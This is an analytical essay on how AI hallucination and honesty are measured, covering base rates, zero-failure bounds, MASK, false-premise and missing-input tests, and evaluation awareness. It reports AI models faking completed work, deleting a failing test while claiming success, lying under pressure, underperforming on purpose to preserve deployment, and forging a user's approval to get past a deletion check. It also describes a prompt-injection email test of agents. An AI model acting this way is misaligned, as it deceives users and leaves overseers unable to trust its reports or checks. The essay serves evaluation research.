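Suppose that questions about invented names make up 0.5% of requests and that a model hallucinates on 40% of them. On everything else, it hallucinates 1% of the time. The overall rate is then

0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 1% = 0.2% + 0.995% ≈ 1.2%.

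If the developer removed every failure on invented names, the overall rate would still be 1.0%. The test score would fall from 40% to zero, but users would see only about a sixth fewer hallucinations. Reducing the rate on all other requests from 1% to 0.8% would help just as much.

The shares vary from person to person. For a librarian who checks doubtful references, 20% of requests might concern things that don't exist. At the same two rates, the model would hallucinate on 8.8% of the librarian's requests, and removing the failures on invented names would lower this to 0.8%.

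The calculation also assumes that the model responds to the probes as it would to real requests of the same kind. Someone who asks about a book that doesn't exist has usually misremembered a real title, and a model may handle that mistake better or worse than a name that a program assembled from parts of other words.

Difficult prompts are still useful because they show a difference with far fewer answers. Testers would need about 42,000 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 1.2% to 1.0% in ordinary use. With invented names, 20 answers from each would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from zero. A developer can therefore use a difficult test to check whether a particular fix has worked, then estimate separately how much difference it makes to users.

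### When a test finds no failures

As models improve, more tests will find no failures at all. A measured rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model hallucinates with probability p on each prompt, and its answers are independent, the chance of no hallucinations in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result by setting this chance to 5%:

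p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this rule, a model with no failures in 200 trials could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 answers without a failure.

This limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. In the example above, two hundred sound answers about invented names would show that such questions probably add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. The test would not measure hallucination in the other 99.5% of requests, which cause most of the hallucinations.

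The trials also have to be independent. If the 200 prompts were different questions about the same ten invented names, the result might be little more informative than ten trials, for which the limit is 26%.

The Astra card has a large example of this problem, though it concerns security, not hallucination. OpenAI tested "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, in 100 simulated sessions. In each session, an agent received 166 emails that tried to trick it into unauthorised actions, such as disclosing private information. None of the 16,600 emails succeeded. If every email were an independent trial, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.02% per email. But emails in the same session reach the same agent with the same history, so it is safer to count sessions. By that count, an attack could still succeed in up to about 3% of sessions.

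### Rates in real conversations

Testers can avoid the weighting problem by sampling prompts from ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models on prompts from ChatGPT traffic and gave the models web access.

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
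| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The two percentages count different errors, because the share of responses includes only responses with a major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures imply an average of about 0.34 incorrect claims per response. If all of those claims were major, the responses with major errors would have to average about seven each, so most of the incorrect claims were probably minor.

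OpenAI tested the same model again in December 2025, for comparison with GPT-5.2. According to the news site Aigazine, the prompts again resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a judge model with web access graded the answers. This time 1.1% of the model's claims were incorrect, a quarter of the earlier rate, but 7.3% of its responses contained a major error, 1.5 times the earlier rate. OpenAI may have changed the sample, the grading or the version of the model. The two results were not comparable, even though both tests used realistic prompts.

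The hallucination sections of OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra cover only conversations that users had flagged, so they give no rate of factual errors in ordinary use. OpenAI also looks for fabricated facts with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. A judge model then checks the replacement for several kinds of bad behaviour. The judge also reads the new model's written reasoning, so it may find evidence of dishonesty that the reply alone would not reveal.

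In a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false reports of completed work. Fabricated facts became more common, but OpenAI did not consider the increase particularly risky. It said that the overall rate was very low and that the judge was less precise for this category than for others.

When fabrication is rare, false flags easily outnumber correct ones, so low precision is hard to avoid. A small change in how a new model phrases its answers could then shift the measured rate more than a real change in fabrication would.

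The simulation adds errors of its own. OpenAI checked it by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the simulated rates with those in actual use. The median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a simulated rate of 30 per 100,000 could easily mean a real rate of 20 or 45. OpenAI also used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of behaviours it compared, so up to one in ten behaviours could appear to have changed when they had not.

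Removing personal details from the conversations may also affect the rate. In a similar test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured an increase in fabricated facts but suspected that this removal had caused false flags. It did not explain how, but a model might invent a name or date to replace one that the user had supplied and OpenAI had deleted. The reply would then contain a real invention, but one the model would have had no reason to make in the original conversation.

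## One model that does well on some honesty tests and worse on others

Like OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (released in September 2026) gave mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 invented inputs and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier Claude models. But it declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and was more likely to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to.

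### What Anthropic tested

| Test | What counts against the model | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: invented inputs | Misdescribing a file, a tool's output or an earlier message | Better than earlier models |
| Audit: false completion claims | Claiming that a task is finished or checked when it isn't | Better than earlier models |
| AA-Omniscience, public questions | Wrong answers | Net score of 57, about level with Mythos 5 |
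| MASK | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | Honest on about 85% of prompts, worse than other recent models |
| Leaked answers | Using a leaked solution without telling the user | 70.1%, better than Opus 5 and about level with Mythos 5 |

The first two results come from an automated audit. An investigator model sets up a simulated situation, plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model, based on about 2,100 scenarios.

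The judge scores every session for invented inputs, even those with no file to misdescribe, so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models. Mythos 5 was the judge and, in two versions, the investigator. The audit may have missed inventions that Mythos 5 would have accepted or made itself, since judge models often share the errors of the models they grade.

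Anthropic also used a classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In the training tasks that all the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

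On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5 because it abstained less, declining only about 2% of the questions. With a net score of 57, it must have answered roughly 77% correctly and 21% incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 on the full test. Anthropic's score on the 600 public questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The public questions may be easier, or the model may have seen some of them in training. Fable's stricter safeguards may also have blocked some questions.

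For the leaked-answer test, Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same package, and checked whether the model told the user where its solution came from. Anthropic charted silent copying as a share of all tasks and as a share of tasks in which the model found the answer, but did not say which share the 70.1% refers to. A copied solution may work perfectly, so it would get full marks on an accuracy test.

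### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model contradicts itself when it has a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) objects to the common practice of using factual accuracy to measure honesty. A more capable model can score higher on accuracy because it knows more, even if it is just as willing to lie.

MASK first establishes what the model says when it isn't under pressure to lie. A tester might ask in neutral terms whether astronauts landed on the moon, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. "Belief" here describes only the model's answers and implies nothing about consciousness. In a separate conversation, the tester instructs the model to say the opposite or gives it an incentive to. If the model's statement contradicts that belief, MASK counts it as a lie. The test measures accuracy separately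 by comparing the belief with the facts.

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer questions about a kettle that is not dishwasher-safe. The shop sells both the kettle and a special brush for cleaning it by hand, so its instructions may push the model towards saying either that the kettle is dishwasher-safe or that it isn't.

| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Is the customer's answer true? | Is it honest? |
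|---|---|---|---|
| Not dishwasher-safe | Not dishwasher-safe | Yes | Yes |
| Not dishwasher-safe | Dishwasher-safe | No | No |
| Dishwasher-safe | Dishwasher-safe | No | Yes |
| Dishwasher-safe | Not dishwasher-safe | Yes | No |

In the second row, the model has accurate knowledge but lies about it. In the third, it is wrong but honest. In the last, it tries to sell a brush by saying something it believes is false but that happens to be true.

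The announcement of MASK, *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, describes more than 1,000 scenarios and reports that larger models were not necessarily more honest.

Anthropic used 904 prompts from the public part of MASK. Mythos 5.1 was honest on about 85% of them, compared with about 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. The standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Claude card, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. If the conditions were the same, Mythos 5.1 did worse than all three.

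Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before users interact with it. When these called for conspiracy theories, Mythos 5.1 more often wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identified the claim as false but described the request as "low-harm".

Whether this is lying depends partly on the audience. A novelist deceives no one by writing a speech for a character who doubts the moon landing, but a visitor who sincerely asks a website's chatbot about the landing may well believe the same claims. Anthropic does not report how many of the failures resembled each case, so some of the drop could reflect greater willingness to play a role. The model's own justification only weakly supports this reading, because it concerned the amount of harm, not whether the reader would know the claim was false.

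The honesty rate also depends on how testers treat evasion. Anthropic counts the share of prompts on which the model "did not contradict" its own belief, so an evasive reply counts as a success. Suppose a model states its belief on 45 of 100 prompts, evades on 40 and contradicts it on 15. Its honesty rate is 85%, but it falls to 75% if testers count only the 60 prompts on which the model took a position.

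MASK can't detect most confabulation. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, it showed no consistent belief for a later answer to contradict. If a model invents the same detail in both the neutral and the pressured conversation, MASK scores it as honest. A model could have a perfect MASK score and still invent an answer to every obscure question.

### False premises and missing inputs

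Two other kinds of test come closer to measuring invention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included both, but the honesty section of the Mythos 5.1 card includes neither. The claim that Mythos 5.1 invents fewer inputs therefore depends mainly on the audit.

A false-premise test asks a question that assumes something untrue, such as "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?" Curie accepted the prize, so a model passes if it corrects the mistake and fails if it invents a reason for the refusal. The PhantomBench questions about invented names are a special case of this test. Models often gave different answers when asked whether a thing existed and when asked what it meant.

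According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures aren't comparable with those in its earlier cards.

The summary calls these figures honesty rates, but a failure may be due to ignorance. A small model may not know whether Curie accepted the prize. To tell ignorance from dishonesty, testers can ask about each premise directly in a separate conversation, as MASK does. Suppose a model accepts 20 false premises out of 100 and, when asked directly, identifies 12 of those 20 as false. It probably didn't know about the other eight. It had the information to reject the 12 but went along with the user anyway, although it may have failed to check the premise while answering.

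A missing-input test removes most of this uncertainty. For example, a user asks for a summary of an attached contract but attaches nothing. The model can tell from the conversation alone that the contract is missing. If it summarises the contract anyway, it has invented the contents. In a related test, a user asks the model to use a tool it doesn't have, such as web search, and the evaluators check whether it reports results. The tests of Mythos Preview for invented tools and inputs used two sets of 500 prompts.

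Like the tests with invented names, these tests need controls, which here are the same requests with the contract attached. The scorer also has to allow for a model that offers a summary labeled as a sample.

### Is an invented answer dishonest?

When a model summarises a contract it was not given, people disagree about whether it has lied or only made a mistake. They also disagree about this for the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave.

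On one view, a confident invention is the kind of guess that Kalai and colleagues argue the usual scoring encourages. A student who guesses in an exam is not lying to the examiner. The model doesn't have the right birthday to hide, and there is no sign that it gives the wrong one in order to mislead. People who hold this view would call a model dishonest only in cases like the moon landing, where it asserts the opposite of what it would otherwise say.

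On the other view, asserting something without grounds is dishonest even if the speaker doesn't know the truth. An examiner expects guesses, but someone who asks a chatbot for a date usually takes a confident reply as a claim to know it. Similarly, a surveyor who tells a buyer that a roof is sound without having looked at it misleads the buyer about the inspection, even if the roof is in perfect condition. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true, and distinguished them from liars, who need to keep track of the truth to hide it.

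Defenders of the first view can reply that the surveyor knows there was no inspection, while a model may have no comparable information about its own ignorance. If it can't distinguish a date it learned from one it has just made up, it can't be concealing the difference. Whether a model can make that distinction is a factual question that testers can investigate.

One approach is to ask the model beforehand whether it knows the answer. If it answers no and then confidently gives a date, it has misrepresented its own knowledge. Another is to change the instructions so that they penalise wrong answers. If the model then stops inventing birthdays but still answers questions about well-known dates, it had some information about which answers were guesses.

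Researchers can also look for evidence in the model's internal activity. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes in words a model's internal activity at one point in a text. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It reported that the second won decisively "in my runs", but it could not run code. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activity at that point included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

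If those descriptions are right, the model was in the surveyor's position and the first view does not fit this case. But the autoencoder's output is also written by a model and could contain inventions. As a control, researchers could apply the autoencoder to similar sessions in which the model had run the simulation. If the word "fabricated" appeared there too, the finding would mean little. A stronger test would be to suppress the internal signal and check whether the model became more or less likely to claim the result.

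The example also can't show how often models knowingly invent things, because Anthropic applied the method to sessions that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. A false claim to have run a program may also be easier for a model to recognise than a false birthday, because the conversation shows that no program ran but may contain no information about the birthday.

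A model's written reasoning sometimes shows more directly than its internal activity that it had information it left out of its answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted one that it could not get to work, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

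Even complete evidence would not settle the whole dispute. If a model had no information about its own ignorance, supporters of the second view could still object to its confident tone. They would then mainly be criticizing the developer, who knows that the model guesses and still lets it present guesses as facts.

### When models recognise a test

Relying on any of these tests means assuming that a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. That assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise a test and adjust its answers. Anthropic lists this among the possible blind spots of its audit, because a model can tell from flaws in a simulated environment that the situation isn't real.

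The November 2026 card for version 5.2 adds a measurement of how often this matters. An investigator model with tools for reading internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

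The 43% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 cheated on 43% of the audit. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. Awareness could improve or worsen behaviour. Anthropic found that in some sessions Mythos 5.1 privately treated the situation as a test and behaved well, while in others it decided that the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action.

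Suppose a model invents something in 1% of all audit sessions, but never in the 43% where awareness affected its choices. Its rate in the other 57% is then 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. If those sessions resemble ordinary use, the true rate is less than twice the measured one.

But the model may recognise a test most easily when the temptation to invent is strongest, because such scenarios look artificial. If it would have invented something in 10% of the recognised sessions had it thought they were real, the rate over all sessions would be

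0.43 × 10% + 1% = 5.3%,

more than five times the measured rate. The share of recognised tests is therefore not enough to correct the result. Testers also need to know what the model would have done in those sessions without recognising them.

A simple way to find out is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat, adding a line that said the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. It came from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice chose the line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier experiments.

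The same work shows that a model's description of its own solution can mislead a scorer who doesn't check it against the code. On a wider set of tasks, peralice at first took some of the flags against Fable 5.2 for grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the descriptions did not match those in the code, so the flags were correct.

OpenAI has found an effect in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

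Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false purpose lowered it. This may help to explain peralice's result, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" also contains a hint about the test's purpose. However, the two studies used different models, and Fable 5.1 hardly responded to the hint.

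Neither study measured invented facts, so applying the results to hallucination takes some guesswork. A list of short factual questions is obviously a quiz, and a model that recognises it may infer that it should show what it knows or that it should avoid mistakes, which would push its hallucination rate in opposite directions. A missing attachment looks like an everyday accident, so a test built on one may be harder to recognise, and its result may be more likely to apply to real use.

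Counting how often models mention tests isn't a reliable substitute for measuring the effect. *Evaluation Awareness*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Part of the increase was therefore closer to a scoring artefact than to a change in how the model reasons about tests.

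According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's model Muse Spark named two testing organisations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning, called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. If a model behaves like this, a low rate on a test it can recognise is poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, however many prompts the test contains.

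### False reports in ordinary use

Researchers can avoid artificial scenarios by studying real sessions. Zhang examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents for programming, and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them.

Anthropic monitored its own internal traffic and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, where a completion is one stretch of output from the model. This rate looks far lower than Zhang's, but a long programming session can contain a hundred or more completions. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 1% of sessions with 100 completions would contain one. The figures also cover different behaviour, since Zhang's concerns overstated success rather than working around restrictions.

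In some of the cases Anthropic found, Fable 5.1 invented user input. In one, it needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it supplied a quotation, beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", that the user had never written. In another, it was counting alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had also made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

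The invented approval and the invented praise would both count as invented inputs in an audit. Only the approval gives much reason to suspect that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it would have got the model past a check blocking its task. Anthropic classed the invented praise as erratic and fairly harmless.
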